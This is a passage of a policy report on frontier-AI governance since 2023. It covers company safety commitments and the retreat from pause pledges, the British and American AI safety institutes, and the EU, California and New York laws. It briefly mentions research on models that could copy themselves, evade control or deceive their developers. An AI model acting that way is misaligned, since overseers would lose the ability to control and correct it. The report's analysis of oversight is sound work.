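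A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as supporting cooperation on tests of new models, but does not list China. According to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, nearly six months later three of the four major developers that had agreed to give the British institute access before release had not done so. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether it would make commitments mandatory, the department replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

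The Seoul commitments were the most specific of the four. In the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it chose them. If it could not keep risks below the thresholds, it would "not ... develop or deploy a model or system at all". This would mean giving up revenue in some circumstances, which no company had promised the White House it would do.

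The companies could avoid being bound in two ways. They set their own thresholds, with advice from their governments "as appropriate", so a company could choose one it was unlikely to reach. They could also change their approach later, as long as they published their reasons.

Governments at Seoul set themselves a similar task. Twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The closing statement in Paris contained none. On that evidence, governments did worse than companies at meeting their deadlines.

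### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the White House promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They searched documents that the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each indicator they found evidence it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

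The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had had over 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the promises already fitted the first group's business better.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the other five companies each got at most two-thirds of the points, so the average cannot exceed about 21%.

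A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to report on their models but not to publish other evidence of what they did, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero on that too. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse there, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

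Other scores were too generous. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half the companies had no models that made either and got the points automatically. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so we can't tell from it how much of this the companies would have done without promising anything.

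The simplest test of the Seoul commitments is whether each company published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twelve published policies at a time when 20 companies had signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories without one, including all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). France's Mistral had not published one either, though the French government hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

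*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by adopting provisions that others had already written. That holds even though AI companies could reasonably object that the older industries had decades to develop their practices.

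The frameworks also left many decisions for companies to make later. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and several measured a company's risks relative to those of its competitors. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company's limit is unclear, outsiders will find it hard to show that the company has crossed it.

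Companies can exceed even the limits they write down and then drop them, as Stelling and colleagues record in the case of Elon Musk's xAI. The company's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, without the report on test results that it had promised. The following month it published its final framework, which omitted the thresholds. No regulator had to approve the release or the final framework.

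Comparing signatories with companies that never signed would help to show whether signing changed anything, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a crude comparison. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a US grade-point scale where 4.0 is an A. Zhipu (now Z.ai), which signed at Seoul, scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, scored 0.87. Mistral signed and came last with 0.33, below the non-signatory DeepSeek. The four highest scorers had all signed, but they also had the largest safety programmes, and the index gives credit for signing. A fair comparison would need scores from before the summit.

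### The promise to pause

The most demanding voluntary commitment was a promise to pause AI development. Anthropic made one in September 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Other developers later published similar policies, and the Seoul commitments called for a similar promise from all signatories.

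On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a third version without the unilateral pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and new sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic therefore promised to tell outsiders more about its risks but gave up its firmest promise about what it would do if they became too high. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its version history.

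Whether Anthropic's policy change broke a promise depends on which promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Anthropic's own policy had always been open to revision, and the Seoul text allowed changes if companies explained them, which Anthropic did. But the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high makes no exception for a race with competitors. A company that will stop only if its rivals stop can therefore have abandoned that promise, even if it explained the change.

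The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. The institute is hardly neutral, since it published the 2023 pause letter, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share its fears about advanced AI. That is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, but it matters less for the finding on pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

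Soon afterwards, some of the same companies spoke in favour of a joint pause. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute complains that these offers would apply only if several leading developers, including American and Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause.

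That complaint is fair in that the companies have hardly bound themselves at all, but their reasoning isn't absurd. If one developer stops and four carry on, the one that stops loses money and the world may be no safer. This is the usual argument for making a rule binding on everyone, and it suggests that a promise to pause was always likely to fail once keeping it became expensive.

Law seems to have moved companies in the other direction. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of their voluntary promises were by then becoming legal duties, but nobody could enforce the promises to stop, which the companies weakened.

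### From Bletchley Park to Manchester

Governments' own texts grew less demanding after Seoul. The Paris statement set companies no new deadline. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) had announced, and called it the AI Impact Summit. In just over two years the summit titles went from "safety" to "action" to "impact", as each host chose a title that suited its priorities.

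The G7 moved in the same direction. Its leaders had written the Hiroshima code to limit the risks of advanced systems, but their June 2025 statement from Kananaskis, Canada, *AI for Prosperity*, concentrated on helping governments and small businesses adopt AI. They didn't withdraw the code, but a voluntary code needs governments to keep asking companies about it, and by then the leaders were focused on adoption.

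Britain is now trying to reverse the trend. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants governments to agree a Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks and beneficial uses of AI. Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, four years after the Bletchley Park summit (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

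This plan seems to have somewhat different origins from Sunak's summit. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, published their exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, Burnham read out a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models. Byrne says that many of Burnham's principles had appeared in a parliamentary report two weeks earlier, though he has an obvious interest in claiming credit for them. Still, an elected committee and a permanent government body were now raising the issue, whereas in 2023 much had depended on a few of Sunak's advisers.

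Agreement will be harder to reach than at Bletchley Park. G20 declarations traditionally need every member's consent, and the members include Russia, which was not at Bletchley. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the United States or China could agree on stricter terms, but it would also exclude most of the leading developers.

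### A substitute for rules or a first stage?

This record can be read in two ways. One is that governments chose promises over rules because companies didn't want the costs of rules, and few politicians wanted to fight companies over an issue that hardly any voter put first. The other is that international regulation normally starts with non-binding agreements, and only that kind of agreement could have included China.

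The first reading explains quite well which promises companies kept. They mostly did what was cheap or helped to sell their products, and four leading developers retreated from the promise that could have cost them most. It also fits Congress's failure to authorise even a testing institute. But it doesn't fit what officials said they were doing. The Biden administration called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS welcomed them on the condition that they led to binding obligations, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

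The second reading has precedents. In 1989 two United Nations agencies introduced a voluntary system that let countries refuse imports of hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and in 1998 governments turned it into a binding treaty, the Rotterdam Convention. But other agreements have stayed voluntary. Governments adopted non-binding principles on forests at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 and still have no global forest treaty. So a voluntary start is weak evidence of whether binding rules will follow.

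The argument about China explains only some of the voluntary agreements. China had no part in the White House commitments or the G7 code, so the need to include it can't explain why those two were voluntary. It did endorse the Bletchley Declaration, which was an achievement while the United States was restricting chip exports to China. But it was missing from the testing statement issued at the same summit and from the Seoul ministerial statement. The lists of countries don't show whether China refused or wasn't asked. Either way, it joined only the vaguest of these agreements between governments. China has also ratified binding treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, so the claim that only a soft agreement could have included it is better limited to agreements made within a few months.

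Both readings could be true of some texts. A British official could have wanted a treaty eventually, known that China would accept only a declaration in 2023, and been relieved to put off a fight with the companies. Official papers from that year would help to separate these motives. The first reading would be much stronger if they showed that ministers had binding rules drafted and dropped them after companies objected to the cost. Drafts with dates for turning promises into law would support the second.

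If the commitments and declarations were a first stage, later agreements should add clearer duties, deadlines and outside checks. That happened in the six months between Bletchley Park and Seoul, but then stopped among governments meeting at the summits. Some legislators carried on by turning parts of the company promises into law. So far, these laws fit the first-stage reading better than the summit texts do.

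Britain's next decisions should be more informative, because it can regulate companies in its own market without China's consent. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament to strengthen oversight at home. That order makes sense if common standards are close, since companies would then face one set of rules. Seeking agreement first also gives the government a convenient reason to put off a difficult bill for at least a year. If the Manchester talks fail and Burnham brings forward a bill anyway, it will be hard to argue that Britain was using diplomacy to avoid imposing rules.

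## Did the institutes and the trained staff outlast the surge?

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and both still existed three years later. By then the British institute had more than a hundred technical staff and a growing budget, while the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Neither institute has a law of its own to protect it. The American one is part of the standards agency NIST. The British one is, according to the AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers could have closed it without a vote.

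| Year | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Safety Institute grows out of a taskforce with £100 million; developers promise access to models | Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| 2024 | Over 30 technical staff by May; first published tests; joint tests with the Americans | $10 million; OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give access before release; joint tests with the British |
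| 2025 | Becomes the AI Security Institute; £240 million in the spending review; publishes a report on trends in frontier AI | Becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; first director leaves; publishes tests of Chinese models |
| 2026 | Over 100 technical staff; over 30 models tested since it began; loses access to new American models for 17 days; another £120 million | Becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; still $10 million; loses two directors; stops publishing |

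### What Britain kept

The most telling budget decision was the £240 million that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, set aside for the AI Security Institute in June 2025, as reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This was four months after the Paris summit, when governments were paying little attention to AI safety. Over three or four years, the money comes to £60 million to £80 million a year, which fits the annual £66 million that the institute reported in 2026. The decision made a project started by a Conservative prime minister part of ordinary departmental spending under Labour. The additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is weaker evidence, because it came in October 2026, after a run of alarming incidents had revived interest.

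The institute also kept enough specialists to do its work. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT (2026). Several of its leaders left or stepped back later that year. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had left by October. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and adviser to the prime minister to become vice-chair, because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But Ian Hogarth and Henry de Zoete, who had both worked for Sunak on AI, were still leading the institute two prime ministers later.

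The institute's subjects changed more than its staff did. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out plans to test four things: capabilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, effects on society such as bias and threats to privacy, the strength of a model's safeguards, and behaviour that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators. Kyle (2025), explaining the change of name to a parliamentary committee, left bias and freedom of speech to other teams in his department. He kept loss of control in the institute's work, citing a warning in the latest International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

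Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, is harsher, arguing that the British and American bodies now "focus only on security risks", meaning threats from malicious actors. Rachovitsa adds that the British institute replaced the phrase "societal impacts" in its public materials with the vaguer "societal resilience". The criticism is fair for discrimination and similar harms, but it doesn't fit the institute's published list of research areas, which includes whether models behave as intended, how to control them if they don't, and whether they could copy themselves or evade control. After the change of name, the UK government also launched the Alignment Project, which offers researchers grants of up to £1 million to work on making AI systems behave as intended. In March 2026 the AI minister was still telling Parliament that the institute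 was researching loss of control (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Research on how AI affects people also continued in part. The institute published a large study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. In 2026 it also compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The narrower gap matters for efforts to contain dangerous capabilities by regulating a few large companies.

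### Access at another government's discretion

The British institute's main weakness is that it cannot require a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House gave way after 17 days, following private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

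The episode suggests that the government did not keep the institute only for show, because a minister thought its access was worth a dispute with Britain's closest ally, and won. But it also showed that officials in Washington could interrupt the institute's most important work without any change in British law. Seventeen days is also a long time when a company may be about to release a model.

Even with full access, the institute cannot stop a release. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's tests had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. DSIT's founding paper described the institute as "not a regulator", with no responsibility for release decisions and no duty to certify any system as safe. These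 limits date from the height of the surge, so the retreat of 2025 did not cause them.

Parliament has also sometimes found it hard to question the institute. The chair of a House of Commons committee complained in September 2026 that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay may have been accidental, but MPs need to know what the institute is finding to defend it from a later government.

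### What happened to the American institute

The American institute made a good start. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let it test new models before release. Later that year it and the British institute published joint tests of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Lutnick kept the agreements when he renamed the institute that June. In September 2025 the renamed institute reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Whatever the merits of the tests, the result suited an administration that had told the institute to help American companies compete.

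The US centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

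In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

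Some critics fear that the White House will now alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible, and advice that reaches the president might achieve more than reports that nobody reads. But while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check which is happening, or whether it still tests for loss of control.

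The centre is also limited by its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, although most leading developers are American. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate how well a model carries out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a model succeeds only after many long attempts, a tester who can afford only a few will wrongly conclude that it's safe.

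The centre has supporters. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Congress had failed to do this in 2024. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI. None of this had produced a larger budget or a permanent director by November. The centre had few declared opponents, but nobody could make neglecting it politically damaging for the administration.

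### The network and the scientific report

The surge also created two international projects that outlasted it. One is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024 to share methods and run joint tests. The United States took part in the first joint exercise but, according to Rachovitsa, not in the second or third, which Britain helped to lead. The American and British governments proposed removing "safety" from the network's name. The other members refused at first, and the head of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". In December 2025 the members adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network carried on without much American help, which is a modest success because most members have small institutes and depend on American companies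 for models to test.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs with support from the British institute, summarises the science of frontier AI. About 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition, with advisers from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026, just before the Indian summit. By design, the report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can endorse it without changing its policies. It has still had some practical use, since Kyle relied on it when explaining to Parliament why the renamed institute should keep studying dangers from the models themselves.

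### The people placed in government

Some donors tried to put expertise into existing government offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit founded in 2022, recruits people with knowledge of AI or biotechnology and trains them in how policy is made. It then matches them with a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank and pays them for a limited term, so the host gets a specialist at no cost. A fellow who wants to stay in government afterwards has to find an ordinary job there.

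In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows with money from Open Philanthropy. Some worked in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and others for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Critics objected that these offices might write rules for companies with ties to the donor. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks.

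That reply answers only part of the criticism. A programme that doesn't select people for their worries about AI can still attract mostly worried people, because they are the most likely to apply. But Horizon was not the only group paying for congressional staff. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a long-established scientific society. Congressional offices are usually willing to take technical experts, whoever pays for them.

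The fellows' influence is easy to exaggerate, because they can explain a subject and draft a bill but cannot make senators vote for it. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Politico named as one of the fellows' hosts, approved the 2024 bill to authorise the American institute, but a few senators were still able to block it.

More than a dozen fellows were placed in government in 2023, but that is little evidence of who stayed. We would need to know how many moved onto the government's own payroll and were still working on frontier AI after January 2025. ML4Good's count of graduates working in AI safety is not a good substitute, because it includes people in companies and charities, and the programme trains participants but doesn't place them in government.

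Recent recruits were also the easiest people for the new administration to dismiss. American federal employees usually serve a probationary period of one or two years, when managers can fire them with few formalities. The safety institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were at risk. In February 2025 Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, though it ended up dismissing about 70 across the agency. The administration was cutting staff throughout the government, so these plans are poor evidence of hostility to AI safety, but they show why general cuts can badly damage a new institute.

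In 2026 it was easier to find people from the 2023 effort in important British posts than in American ones. Leung, who had helped set up the British institute, spent part of the year as both its technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser. Britain had given such people permanent jobs in a body with its own budget, whereas a fellow in Washington depended on a host office that might change its priorities or close after an election defeat.

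### Did the institutes last because few people opposed them?

Leicht, who admired the institutes for provoking so little opposition, warned that an institute attracts the opponents of any contentious policy its government attaches to it. The American institute was created alongside Biden's executive order, and the next two years fit that warning well. Cruz opposed a law for the American institute because he associated it with Biden, while the British institute, which had no such order to defend, kept growing. However, the British government also supported its institute's work and the American government did not, so the comparison can't show how much the institutes' origins mattered.

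A less flattering explanation for their survival is that a body without statutory powers can last by accepting whatever agenda a new government sets. Kyle told the British institute to stop working on bias, and it did. Lutnick told the American one to defend American technology, and its best-known publication that year was an unfavourable report on a Chinese rival. A body that changes its work whenever a minister asks may survive for decades without doing what its founders wanted.

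This objection is right about how the institutes survived, but they may still have survived in substance. An institute has survived in substance if it still tests for the dangers that led governments to create it, gets access to models early enough for its results to matter, employs people who can find problems, and can report findings that its government would prefer not to hear.

The British institute meets most of this standard. It still studies weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and has the staff to do so. Its access to models is good but insecure. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent by the institute's directors, contains the warning about AI-built models that Burnham read out in answer to Byrne. The letter is good evidence that the institute can raise loss of control with a prime minister. It is weaker evidence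 of the institute's independence, because Burnham was about to call for human control of AI and had good reason to welcome the warning.

The American centre meets much less of the standard. It kept its testing agreements and main subjects when it was renamed in 2025, which was a success under a hostile government, but a year later it had lost two directors and gone silent. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration had not explained who would monitor it. The centre was the obvious candidate because it had been set up to test those companies' models.

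Patashnik's work on lasting reforms suggests that an institute can also protect itself by becoming useful to people outside government. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. They also describe a British industry of think tanks and testing firms that has grown around the institute and the Bletchley Park summit. They credit this industry with 12,500 jobs, although that number seems to cover checks on all kinds of AI, many of them unrelated to frontier models. These organisations would lose something if the institute closed, so they have a reason to defend it whoever is prime minister, but less reason to insist that it keep studying loss of control.

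A legal right to test models before release would address the weakness the White House exposed in September 2026. It would also end the voluntary arrangement Leicht admired. Developers have tolerated the British institute partly because they can refuse it, and some would probably fight a law that took that choice away.

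## Which binding rules followed, and do they owe anything to 2023?

While Congress argued over drafts, legislatures elsewhere passed laws on frontier AI. By December 2026, developers of the most powerful models had binding duties in the European Union, California and South Korea, and New York's were due to start on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
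|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Document every model; test the largest ones, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models and safety incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
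| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration and a fee | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Starts in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies generally, with safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks; monitor for accidents | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |

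A developer with the equivalent of $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined $300 million under the European rules, but only $1 million for a violation in California and about $20,000 in South Korea.

Three questions help to show how much these rules owe to 2023: whether anyone had proposed the rule before then, whether it uses ideas that spread that year, such as computing thresholds and published safety frameworks, and whether people or organisations from the surge helped to write it. Borrowed wording alone would not prove that a law depended on the surge, since legislators who already wanted a law might have copied the nearest available text.

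### Europe started before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft mainly regulated uses of AI, with strict rules for systems that rank job applicants, for example, but no separate duties for general-purpose models. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), France proposed extending the Act to those models in 2022. That was some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 2023 surge did not start the Act or the effort to cover general-purpose models.

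The surge probably had more to do with the duties on the largest models. In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit, EU negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. According to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* (2026), every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test whether their models can be made to misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

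The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Regulators can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or number of users. An introductory passage in the Act lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. The governments at Bletchley Park and in the G7 had just discussed the same dangers.

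Some of those governments then tried to keep the duties out of the law. Within weeks of endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper for self-regulation of general-purpose models. Kraus connects France's change of mind to Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Leicht writes that safety advocates, who were mainly pushing to include general-purpose models, ended up helping to rescue the whole bill at the last minute. The advocates of 2023 therefore seem to have done more for these duties than some of the governments that signed the declaration.

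The people who worked on frontier risk in 2023 had a clearer role in the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group that drafted its technical safety measures, and one of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up the British institute. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of the largest models agree to write a safety and security framework and to set limits on the risks they will accept from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

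The Act also lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. None of the American state laws contains this power.

### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much tougher than SB 53, the law it eventually passed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the first bill in February 2024 and the second in January 2025. The table draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

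| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Before training | Security measures and a way to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Before release | Risk assessment, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | A public report on the model |
| Outside audits | Required | Developers describe how they use outside evaluators |
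| Supervision | A new Board of Frontier Models | The attorney general and the emergency services office |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, written safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and proposed public computing cluster, called CalCompute. It dropped almost everything that could have kept a model off the market, and it lowered the fines. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first offence could easily have exceeded $10 million.

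Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance on national security risks as evidence that experts were already working on the problem. The 2023 surge had helped to produce both the bill and the institute he cited in vetoing it.

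Newsom asked three academic leaders to advise on a replacement, and their group reported in June 2025. Tech Policy Press reports that Wiener's office then changed SB 53 to match the group's recommendations more closely. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0 in May, but that version did not yet require anyone to publish a safety framework, so the unanimous vote is a poor measure of support for that requirement. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

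Legislators had also weakened the bill over the summer to reduce opposition. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The law that remained still covers the main dangers discussed in 2023. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage, the same threshold the Great American AI Act later used. To count, the harm must involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Biden's order had used much the same three examples.

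Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. An AI agent that broke into a company's network without injuring anyone would usually not qualify, unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe much more likely. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue also have some reporting duties, but the law sets no fine if they fail to report.

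### Where did the duty to publish a framework come from?

At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one that describes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the protections they apply. They must also explain how they review those protections before releasing a model, how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside evaluators. In both cases, companies choose their own thresholds and can change them later if they publish their reasons, which SB 53 requires them to do within 30 days.

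The legislature described the duty as an extension of existing practice, finding in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that the duty was in line with companies' voluntary commitments and required little compared with what they were already doing. Anthropic proposed a similar law that would require developers to publish their frameworks and certify that they were following them.

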